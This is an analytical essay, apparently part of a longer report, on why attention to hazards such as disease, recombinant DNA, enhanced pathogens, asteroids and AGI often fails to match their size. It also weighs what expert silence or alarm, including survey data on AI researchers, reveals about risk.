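The gap between research and need can narrow even if research priorities don't change. In *Global distribution of research efforts*, Schmallenbach, Bley and colleagues (2025) matched 8.6 million articles to disease burdens and found that the gap between the two distributions halved from 1999 to 2019. When they recalculated the gap with each disease's share of research fixed at its 1999 level, it shrank by almost exactly as much. Infectious diseases had declined in poorer regions, so the world's disease burden had moved closer to what researchers were already studying.

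The COVID-19 pandemic was an exception. Respiratory infections and tuberculosis rose from 8% of the global disease burden in 2019 to 16% in 2021, and their share of research rose from 3% to at least 12% by 2020. Researchers can evidently change topics quickly when a new disease threatens the countries that pay for most research.

Attention to disease therefore partly tracks importance. More harmful diseases usually get more research, especially in the countries where the harm occurs, but funding is not reallocated when the harm shifts.

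### Why some diseases get more than their share

Wealth explains much of the global pattern, since governments mostly pay for research on their own citizens' illnesses. Yegros-Yegros and colleagues found that 23 large drug companies spread their work across diseases much as public research does, although companies might be expected to favour profitable diseases more strongly. The researchers suspect that the companies influence universities, but both may be responding to the same rich countries.

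Prestige had a smaller and less consistent effect. Leading journals accepted articles on poor countries' diseases at least as readily as other articles. But researchers in middle-income countries such as China and India got more citations for work on rich countries' diseases, which gives them a reason to neglect illnesses common at home.

Differences in tractability can make a large mismatch between attention and importance reasonable. According to *Global Ophthalmology Research Output Relative to Disease Burden and National Income, 2011–2021*, refractive errors and cataract caused 90% of the burden from five eye diseases but got 53% of the articles, while glaucoma caused 5% and got 31%. If research were equally useful for all five, the loss under the simple model would be 29% of the effort. But glasses correct most refractive errors and surgery removes cataracts, so the people still affected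 mainly need an optician or a surgeon, whereas no treatment restores sight lost to glaucoma.

Ballreich and colleagues doubt that tractability explains NIH budgets well. They think it unlikely that the same diseases would offer the best scientific opportunities 11 years apart, and point to the staff and researchers who have built careers on particular diseases. Successful research can also make a disease look overfunded by reducing its burden. HIV/AIDS's share of the American disease burden fell by 40% over those 11 years, partly because of drugs from earlier research, while its NIH funding fell by 19% after inflation.

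Patient advocacy also affects which diseases get research funding. The sociologist Rachel Kahn Best examined 53 diseases over 19 years in *Disease Politics and Medical Research Funding* (2012). Diseases with strong advocacy groups gained millions of dollars more than others, according to the University of Michigan's *Disease advocacy has changed how medical research is funded*. Lung cancer and liver disease received less funding because of stigma. Patients with pancreatic cancer often died too soon to campaign.

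Campaigning also pushed funders to consider need. After AIDS activists had won more research funding than any other disease received, groups for other diseases complained that they got fewer "dollars per death". Policymakers then pressed the NIH to follow mortality more closely, although its officials preferred scientific criteria. Interest groups competing for a budget can thus force a reluctant funder to measure importance. They can also weaken the link between funding and need. NIH spending on Alzheimer's disease and other dementias more than quadrupled between 2008 and 2019, while their share of the disease burden hardly changed. Carter and Gevorkian attribute most of the increase to a political decision in 2016.

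### Deaths and news coverage

News coverage follows deaths much less closely than research funding follows disease burden. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared US deaths from 15 causes in 2023 with coverage of those causes in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and Fox News' website. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of these deaths and got 7% of the coverage. In the *New York Times*, homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths, and terrorism's share of coverage was more than 18,000 times its share of deaths.

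The terrorism figure is less informative than it looks, because only 16 people died from terrorism in the United States that year and almost any coverage would produce a huge ratio of coverage to deaths. Many of the articles were also probably about attacks abroad. The three outlets' coverage was similar, which makes political bias an unlikely explanation. Our World in Data suggests that editors and readers want novelty, and heart disease deaths aren't novel because nearly 2,000 Americans die of it every day.

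Coverage also responds weakly to changes in the number of deaths. Calvin Isch studied 14 causes of death in more than 800,000 articles published from 1999 to 2020, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *How News Coverage Distorts America's Leading Causes of Death*. In *Death in the news*, Isch reports that changes in deaths accounted for only about 2% of changes in coverage. Coverage and deaths rose together for Alzheimer's disease but had no visible connection for cancer. The studies of disaster news, by contrast, found that coverage of natural disasters rises with the death toll.

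*Actual Causes of Death in Relation to Media, Policy, and Funding Attention* (Pilar, Eyler and colleagues, 2020) extended the comparison to Congress. It ranked ten underlying causes, such as tobacco and poor diet, by deaths and by several kinds of attention. The rank correlations with deaths were −0.02 and 0.18 for two media databases, 0.27 for bills, 0.19 for laws and 0.16 for federal grants. With only ten causes, a correlation below about 0.65 could plausibly be due to chance, so these results are compatible with no relationship or a moderate one. The mismatch is clearer in individual cases. Tobacco killed about 440,000 Americans in 2017, second only to poor diet, yet it was mentioned in fewer new laws than any other cause on the list.

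### Recombinant DNA

It is harder to judge how much attention a hazard deserved when nobody can count the deaths. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put genes from a monkey virus into a bacterium. The virus caused tumours in hamsters, and relatives of the bacterium live in the human gut. After a colleague objected that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, Berg postponed the experiment.

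Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* in July 1974 asking colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments until someone had assessed the danger. Biologists largely complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar and agreed that most work could resume with precautions matched to the estimated risk, such as using weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside a laboratory. In 1976 the NIH turned these ideas into rules for the research it funded.

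The estimates were guesses, because nobody had data. The evidence over the next few years was reassuring. Specialists in infectious disease concluded that the standard laboratory strain was very unlikely to become capable of causing an epidemic. Experimenters put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and found it far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH began relaxing its rules in the late 1970s. James Watson, who had signed Berg's letter, came to regard the alarm as a mistake.

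That judgement relies on hindsight. A pause of several months was a small sacrifice compared with the epidemic that biologists feared, so it could have been sensible even if an epidemic was unlikely. It also helped the scientists politically. Congress considered several bills to regulate the research in 1977 but passed none, and the existing NIH rules gave opponents of those bills a good argument. The attention came early but was narrow, because the organisers limited the meeting to laboratory safety and left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering genes.

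### Experiments that make pathogens more dangerous

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely spread between people. The researchers wanted to know which mutations health officials should watch for. Critics feared that there would be an accident or that someone would copy the work.

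An American advisory board on biosecurity asked the journals to leave out key details, then reversed itself, and both studies appeared in full in 2012. Flu researchers meanwhile announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, but the pause lasted a year. Attention rose again in 2014, after American government laboratories mishandled anthrax and H5N1 and someone found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. None of these accidents involved an enhanced virus. That October the White House stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The funding pause ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for the riskiest proposals, but officials sent only a handful of projects through it.

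Scientists never agreed on the size of the danger. In 2014 the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of such work in one laboratory had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier replied that, with his laboratory's precautions, its work would cause an infection that spread to others less than once in 33 billion years. The estimates differ by a factor of more than a million, mostly because Lipsitch and Inglesby used accident records from many laboratories, while Fouchier lowered his estimate for each extra safeguard in his own.

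COVID-19 brought the question far more attention but didn't settle it. Some American politicians argued that the virus had come from a laboratory in Wuhan that had received NIH money, while many virologists thought an animal source was more likely, and opinion increasingly split along party lines. In May 2024 the Biden administration issued a broader review policy, to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before it did, President Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous experiments of this kind in countries such as China, and a pause elsewhere until his science office had written a replacement policy. The office missed its 120-day deadline. That summer the NIH suspended dozens of projects, and some of the researchers protested that their work wasn't dangerous.

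### Asteroids

Asteroids are a useful comparison because no scientist or company creates the hazard, so nobody has to stop profitable or prestigious work to reduce it. If people ridiculed asteroid risk too, commercial interests can't be the only source of ridicule.

Astronomers who wanted to search for dangerous asteroids in the 1980s and early 1990s complained that people ridiculed the subject, a problem they called the "giggle factor". They met this ridicule even though there had been strong evidence since 1980 that an impact helped to kill the dinosaurs. In 1992 a NASA working group, which Congress had requested, proposed a network of telescopes to find asteroids more than a kilometre wide, large enough to threaten civilisation, but NASA did not build the network. A related meeting, at which weapons scientists discussed deflecting asteroids with nuclear explosives, made the subject easier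 to mock.

Yet the risk from impacts was the easiest of the three hazards to calculate. Scientists can use craters on the Moon and counts of known asteroids to estimate how often objects of each size hit Earth. In January 1994, Clark Chapman and David Morrison estimated in *Nature* that an American's lifetime chance of dying from an impact was about 1 in 20,000, similar to the chance of dying in a plane crash. The chance is this high, even though the largest impacts are very rare, because one could kill a large share of humanity.

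In July 1994, more than 20 fragments of the comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 struck Jupiter and left dark marks, some about as wide as the Earth. Astronomers learned little from the impacts about how often the Earth would be hit, but people could watch them on television. That month, a House committee asked NASA for a plan to catalogue the large asteroids near the Earth within ten years. In 1998 NASA committed to finding 90% of them within a decade.

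The four-year delay means that the comet's impact on Jupiter can't fully explain NASA's survey. In March 1998 astronomers had briefly warned that a large asteroid might hit the Earth in 2028, and Hollywood released two films about impacts that year. The survey was also cheap, at a few million dollars a year. NASA met its target only slightly late, and found no large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in the foreseeable future. Attention therefore reduced the estimated risk even though no asteroid was deflected. In 2005 Congress also told NASA to find 90% of objects wider than 140 metres by 2020, but gave it too little money, and NASA had found fewer than half by then.

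### Comparing the three hazards

| | Recombinant DNA | Enhanced pathogens | Asteroids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who raised the alarm | Biologists who did the research | Mostly scientists outside the experiments | Astronomers |
| Could anyone calculate the danger? | No | Rival estimates differed enormously | Yes, roughly |
| Who bore the cost of action | The same biologists | Researchers who wanted to continue | Taxpayers, at first a few million dollars a year |
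| Visible event | None before the pause | Laboratory accidents, then COVID-19 | Comet impacts on Jupiter |
| Existing agency | NIH, which also funded the research | NIH, which also funded the research | NASA, once Congress pressed it |

The sacrifices that action required fit the outcomes best. Biologists in 1974 could stop their own experiments without having to persuade an opponent, and the asteroid search required only a little public money. Critics of enhanced pathogen research wanted other people to give up their work, and the policy changed repeatedly. The air pollution controls that Gary delayed would also have placed a burden on someone powerful.

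A visible event was neither necessary for a risk to get attention nor enough to produce lasting policy. Recombinant DNA got prompt attention without one, while the laboratory accidents of 2014 and the pandemic led to pauses and orders but no lasting settlement. The comet impact on Jupiter in 1994 had more effect, probably because astronomers had a costed plan ready, as studies of focusing events would predict. Calculating the risk wasn't enough either, since NASA already had the essential numbers in 1992. But the calculations did give NASA a target that Congress could check, such as finding 90% of objects above a given size, and nobody has found a comparable target for laboratory viruses.

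Having a responsible agency helped only when the agency had a reason to act. The NIH had to restrict research that it also funded. American nuclear planners had full responsibility for estimating damage but left out fire. NASA lost nothing by finding asteroids, but it still waited for Congress to act.

AGI risk most closely resembles the risk from enhanced pathogens in that estimates differ widely, critics and developers disagree about whether the work should continue, and restrictions would fall on people who want to carry on. One difference is that some AGI developers have raised the alarm themselves, as Berg did. Berg's letter got other researchers to stop, but AGI developers haven't been able to do the same with their competitors.

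Three cases are too few to establish a general rule from these resemblances. Even if each of the five points had only two possible answers, there would be 32 combinations, and the table contains three. The cases also influenced one another, because biologists and officials arguing over bird flu in 2012 knew about Asilomar and could copy or reject it. All three are well known because they eventually got attention, so they provide no evidence about hazards that experts raised and everyone then forgot. A better test would follow every hazard on a list made before anyone knew which would become prominent.

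## Whether expert inattention shows that a risk is small

For much of the 2010s, people who doubted AGI risk could point out that those who knew most about AI seemed unworried. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes two researchers, Dubhashi and Lappin, who called the chance of a "singularity" (roughly, an intelligence explosion) "exceedingly small" for the foreseeable future and added that most leading AI researchers agreed. Yampolskiy, who works on AI safety, replies that voting doesn't settle facts, since mathematicians would be wrong even if they all believed that two and two made five.

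That is true, but it doesn't answer the argument. Airline passengers can't check a wing for cracks, so it is sensible for them to take comfort from the calm of engineers who can. Their calm is good evidence because engineers inspect wings, know what a dangerous crack looks like and would ground the aircraft if they found one. The argument about AGI needs similar conditions:

1. If the risk were serious, competent experts would have examined it.
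2. Having examined it, they would have recognised it.
3. Having recognised it, they would have said so and acted.
4. They have not said so or acted.

So the risk is probably small. A few careless or timid experts don't refute this argument, because each premise only has to be likely. The argument fails if a whole field shared a reason not to look or not to speak.

### Whether experts had examined the risk

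When Vael Gates interviewed AI researchers in 2022, many had never heard of AI alignment. Field (2025) measured such gaps more systematically in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning took part. They rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning.

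| Concept | Meaning | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Making AI reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | Systems with different goals pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Designing AI to pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% |
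| Machine learning algorithms | Methods by which computers learn from data | 0% |
| Logistic regression | A standard way to predict a yes-or-no outcome | 2% |
| Markov random fields | A way to represent how many uncertain quantities depend on one another | 41% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | Choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training data | 43% |

Instrumental convergence is central to Bostrom's case for AGI risk. In Field's survey, 21% of experts knew the concept fairly well or better, and another 16% or so knew a little about it. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of it, which leaves out the second group.

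People can understand an idea without knowing its name, so these familiarity figures may understate how many respondents understood the ideas. Most people who train neural networks do something very like empirical risk minimisation every day, yet 43% of this sample barely knew the term. Similarly, 63% were unfamiliar with the term "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI.

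Field also found that the people least familiar with these concepts tended to be the least concerned. Of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

The evidence linking familiarity with safety concepts to concern about catastrophic risks is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Around 25 people knew scalable oversight well, so the 15% reported for that group is about four people. The sample also included a handful of professional safety researchers, most of them from the AI safety fellowship that supported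 the survey. They knew the terms and were far more worried than everyone else, so they could account for much of the correlation even if there were no link among other researchers. In AI Impacts' much larger surveys, people who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines rated the danger about the same as other respondents did, or somewhat higher.

Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that learning about AI safety makes people worry, because people who are already worried may read more about it and people who find it absurd may stop reading. Field tested whether reading changes opinions by randomly giving respondents one of four short passages. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Opinions hardly changed, and Field found no significant difference between the passages. This is weak evidence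 against the idea that sceptics only need to hear the arguments. But only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per passage, and reading for a few minutes is very different from studying a subject.

For the argument from silence, it matters less which came first. If many unworried researchers haven't studied the risk, their lack of worry doesn't come from an inspection, as the engineers' does. It may still be some evidence that the risk is small, because someone who knows how AI works can recognise a silly claim about it without studying it closely. Most astronomers have never studied astrology in depth, but that doesn't make their opinion of it less credible. How far to trust such quick judgements about AI depends on whether expertise in building it helps people see where it might lead.

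### Which experts would recognise it

In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998) argued that people who rely on a technology can be more confident in it than those who build it, contrary to the usual expectation. He had earlier studied the guidance systems of nuclear missiles. The engineers who produced the accuracy figures knew how many assumptions lay behind them and had some doubts. Officials who relied on the figures, but had no part in producing them, were more certain. People committed to a rival weapon had the greatest doubt, among them Barry Goldwater, who made the missiles' supposed accuracy an issue in his 1964 presidential campaign. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the making of the knowledge, the line starts fairly high with the engineers, dips with the officials and rises again with the supporters of rival weapons. The dip is the certainty trough.

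Climate scientists can doubt the models they work with. The Christian Science Monitor's *Behind the climate hype* quotes the climate scientist Katharine Hayhoe: "The more you know about models, the less you trust them". She still uses them, partly because scientists can check them against past climates.

If AI follows the same pattern, a product manager's confidence that the company's model is safe should reassure us less than the same confidence from someone who studies how the model works. But a researcher who sees models fail every day may doubt both that anyone can control a much more powerful one and that anyone will build one soon. The trough is therefore a reason to distrust secondhand certainty, but it doesn't predict whether the people nearest the work will be alarmed or calm.

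It is also hard to say who is close to the work. Myanna Lahsen, who observed and interviewed climate modellers, found that producers and users of knowledge are hard to separate, and that modellers were sometimes worse than some users at spotting their own models' flaws. The problem is greater for AGI because nobody has built it. Machine learning researchers are close to today's systems, but the argument from silence depends on expertise about what future systems would do.

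Yampolskiy thinks people have been listening to the wrong experts. Someone who knows everything about cement, he writes, isn't necessarily an expert on where to put a building's emergency exits. That is a fair objection to treating every AI researcher as an authority on AGI risk, but it would also be a mistake to count only safety researchers. People who look into AGI risk and conclude that it is small usually move to other work, so a poll of those who remain would overstate how convincing the evidence is. Similarly, most specialists in the philosophy of religion believe in God, while most philosophers don't, and one likely reason is that believers are more drawn to the subject.

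Yampolskiy admits that he would benefit if the field of AI safety flourished, and proposes juries of scientists from outside the field to judge the evidence. Jurors would have less at stake, but they would also know less about AI. The superforecasters in the study by Karger and colleagues were close to such a jury, and they thought extinction much less likely than the AI experts did. They were asked to consider the question, so their judgement is better evidence that the risk is small than expert inattention is.

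Experts can also examine a claim and get it wrong. Yampolskiy's example is continental drift, which most geologists rejected for decades before accepting it. But one famous mistake doesn't show how often expert majorities are wrong, and far more rejected theories have stayed rejected than have later been accepted.

### Whether they would speak, and whether they are still silent

Fear of ridicule and of harm to their careers gave researchers who recognised the risk some reason to keep it to themselves. Yampolskiy describes another kind of pressure: after he and a colleague wrote a paper on how someone might deliberately create a malevolent AI, some senior researchers contacted them, concerned about its effect on the development and funding of AI research. Such concern would make a cautious colleague hesitate to speak, though it isn't a demand for silence, and Yampolskiy is the only source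 for this account.

Scientists may also wait because they think it is their duty. Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism official, calls this "scientific reticence" in an interview with Big Think. His example is James Hansen, a climate scientist who warned that sea levels would rise much faster than the UN predicted. Critics told Clarke that Hansen wasn't really using the scientific method. Hansen replied that to test his prediction by experiment, he would have to melt Greenland repeatedly. Many AI researchers distrust long chains of reasoning about systems that don't exist yet. That is often a good habit, but a researcher who follows it strictly will say nothing about a danger from AGI, whether or not the danger is real.

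The claim that experts haven't said anything was roughly true of deep learning in 2013 but is now false. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have warned of extinction, and many respondents to AI Impacts' surveys take the possibility of catastrophe seriously. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated and 42% that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. At least a fifth must have thought both that the risks were overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them, which is a reasonable combination of views.

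Few researchers have changed what they work on because of the risk. But their inaction is weaker evidence that the risk is small than silence would be, because changing fields is hard even for people who are worried. A sceptic today would have stronger evidence in the views of experts who have considered the risk and rejected it, such as Yann LeCun. The doubts of the 2009 AAAI panel were likewise stronger evidence than the silence of researchers who had never thought about the subject.

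### How much silence tells us

Bayes' theorem shows how much anyone should learn from silence. Let $R$ mean that the risk is serious and $S$ that experts are silent about it. Then

$$\frac{P(R \mid S)}{P(\text{not } R \mid S)} = \frac{P(R)}{P(\text{not } R)} \times \frac{P(S \mid R)}{P(S \mid \text{not } R)}.$$

The last fraction compares how likely silence is if the risk is serious with how likely it is if the risk isn't serious. Silence is informative only when these two probabilities differ greatly.

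Suppose someone starts with a 20% probability that a risk is serious. In an attentive field, experts would examine a serious risk, then recognise it, then speak up, each with a 95% chance. Together, these give an 86% chance that they raise the alarm and a 14% chance that they stay silent. If the risk isn't serious and they raise a false alarm 5% of the time, they stay silent 95% of the time. Hearing nothing should then lower the probability that the risk is serious from 20% to about 4%.

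Now suppose the chances in a less attentive field are 50%, 60% and 50%. Together they give only a 15% chance that experts would raise the alarm about a serious risk. Experts would stay silent 85% of the time if the risk were serious and 95% if it weren't, so their silence should lower the probability that the risk is serious only from 20% to 18%.

The table also includes a field where alarm spreads easily, as in the cascades that Kuran and Sunstein described.

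| Field | Alarm if the risk is serious | Alarm if it isn't | Probability after silence | Probability after alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 86% | 5% | 4% | 81% |
| Inattentive | 15% | 5% | 18% | 43% |
| Easily alarmed | 60% | 35% | 13% | 30% |

The numbers are invented, but Krueger's and Gates's accounts suggest that AI research in the early 2010s was much closer to the inattentive field than the attentive one. If so, researchers' silence was only weak evidence that AGI was safe, though it was not evidence that AGI was dangerous. Silence lowers the probability in all three rows, if only slightly, and someone who started at 1% for other reasons would still be at about 1%.

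Weak evidence from each of many experts adds up if they make up their minds independently. Suppose each of 20 experts has a 15% chance of speaking up if the risk is serious and a 5% chance if it isn't. The chance that all 20 stay silent is then about nine times lower if the risk is serious, so their silence should cut the probability of a serious risk from 20% to below 3%. But experts who went to the same conferences and share the same attitudes and gaps in their reading are far from independent. Their silence is stronger evidence than one person's, but much weaker than that of 20 independent experts. There is therefore good reason to pay attention when experts from separate fields or countries, with different funders, have all looked and found nothing.

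### Whether alarm shows that a risk is large

The same test applies to inferring from widespread alarm that a danger is real. Alarm is strong evidence when people in the field pay close attention to the risk, and much weaker when they repeat each other's fears. Even people who know the work well can overestimate a danger, as biologists did with recombinant DNA.

When experts are reluctant to speak, a warning from them can be strong evidence even though their silence is weak evidence. If experts in the inattentive field raised false alarms only 1% of the time instead of 5%, an alarm would increase the probability from 20% to 79%, while silence would still leave it near 18%. Hinton and Bengio's warnings in 2023 were somewhat stronger evidence because both had earlier played down the danger. By September 2026, when a senator could discuss extinction on a talk show, raising the alarm had become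 much easier. Listeners could then learn very little about AI from another politician's warning. They could still learn a lot from a researcher who cited new experiments, because they could examine the experiments.

Judging past alarms by whether the disaster happened can mislead. The blog Bayesian Investor (2018) lists two failed warnings: the population bomb, a prediction that famines would increase from the 1970s, and the Y2K bug, which people feared would make computers fail on 1 January 2000. Programmers spent years fixing the Y2K bug, so the quiet New Year doesn't show that the problem was imaginary. The blogger also remarks that people who heed a warning may later play down the risk it helped them avoid.

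### Clarke and Eddy's criteria

In 2017 Clarke and R. P. Eddy, who runs an intelligence firm, published *Warnings*, a book about how to recognise a correct warning before the disaster. They call people whose correct warnings are ignored Cassandras, after the Trojan princess in Greek myth whose true prophecies nobody believed. Their examples include Harry Markopolos, who went to the US Securities and Exchange Commission six times with evidence that Bernie Madoff's fund was a fraud, and Ivor van Heerden, who warned that New Orleans's levees couldn't withstand a powerful hurricane.

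From these cases they derived a "Cassandra Coefficient". According to The Washington Times (2017), it has 24 factors in four groups, and the user scores each group as high, medium, low or absent. Clarke explained the groups to Big Think:

- **The person warning** is an internationally recognised expert who relies on data, hasn't predicted disasters before and feels personally responsible for raising the alarm.
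- **The decision-makers** have other plans, don't understand the evidence or aren't clearly in charge.
- **The issue** is complex, would require enormous changes or has never happened before.
- **The critics** dismiss the warning without showing that the data are wrong.

Clarke considers the person the most important of the four. According to MIT News, he also said in a talk that people with a legitimate warning are willing to let other experts test it.

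Clarke and Eddy applied the method to AI and asked whether Eliezer Yudkowsky was "a modern-day Cassandra". His case fits three of the groups of criteria well. AGI would be unprecedented, nobody was clearly in charge of it, and Andrew Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars is the kind of dismissal they had in mind. Yudkowsky fits the description of the person giving the warning less well. Clarke and Eddy call him divisive, most AI researchers didn't regard him as a leading expert, and he had no data on superintelligence because none existed. Hinton, who began warning in 2023, fits that description much better, though he has no data on superintelligence either.

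The method confuses whether a warning is correct with whether people will ignore it. Distracted officials and dismissive critics help explain why a correct warning fails, but inventors of perpetual motion machines face them too. Clarke and Eddy's allowance for scientific reticence has the same weakness. It spares Hansen an unreasonable demand for proof, but it would also excuse someone whose prediction was untestable and wrong.

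A more basic objection is that Clarke and Eddy drew their criteria from warnings they already knew had come true. In The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras*, Clarke explains that they developed the criteria from past cases and then applied them to present ones. Shelf Awareness' *Warnings* (2017) describes the book's seven past cases as "accurate visions of looming disasters". Such cases can show how often correct warnings have a feature, but using Bayes' theorem to estimate whether a new warning is correct also requires knowing how often mistaken warnings have it.

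Suppose 90% of correct warnings meet the criteria. If 90% of mistaken warnings also meet them, the criteria don't help us tell the two apart. If only 10% of mistaken warnings do, the criteria are very good, but most of the warnings that meet them may still be mistaken. When one warning in a hundred is correct, 1,000 warnings will include ten correct ones, of which nine meet the criteria, and 990 mistaken ones, of which 99 do. Someone who acted on every warning that met the criteria would be right about 8% of the time. A reader of The Pennsylvania Gazette similarly argued that a person who forecast an economic slump for every major city would be right about a few of them and shouldn't be "hailed as a genius".

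Bayesian Investor, a blogger who picks investments for a living, raises the same problem from experience. The book praises an analyst who foresaw Citigroup's near-collapse in 2008, but thousands of equally competent people warn that something is wrong with some company, and the blogger sees too little difference between the warnings that prove right and those that don't. The blogger also applied the coefficient to Madoff, one of the cases it was based on, and concluded that the warnings deserved fairly low priority. Clarke and Eddy might score the case differently, but a method whose results depend so heavily on who applies it can't settle a dispute about AI.

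Heeded warnings are also hard to compare with ignored ones. According to the same review, many people told Japanese officials that their tsunami precautions were inadequate, and one of them succeeded in getting a nuclear site protected. The only difference the reviewer could find in the book was that this person seemed more confident, or perhaps louder.

Clarke and Eddy want a National Warning Office within the Executive Office of the President to look for possible disasters that no part of government is addressing, and to test the claims of people who warn about them. This proposal doesn't depend on the coefficient. Bayesian Investor thinks the office is cheap enough to try but doubts that it would make much difference. Even if officials ignored its warnings, such an office could make a lack of alarm more informative. If its staff had to examine neglected risks and publish their findings,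 a report that found little to fear from a risk would be real evidence that the risk was small.
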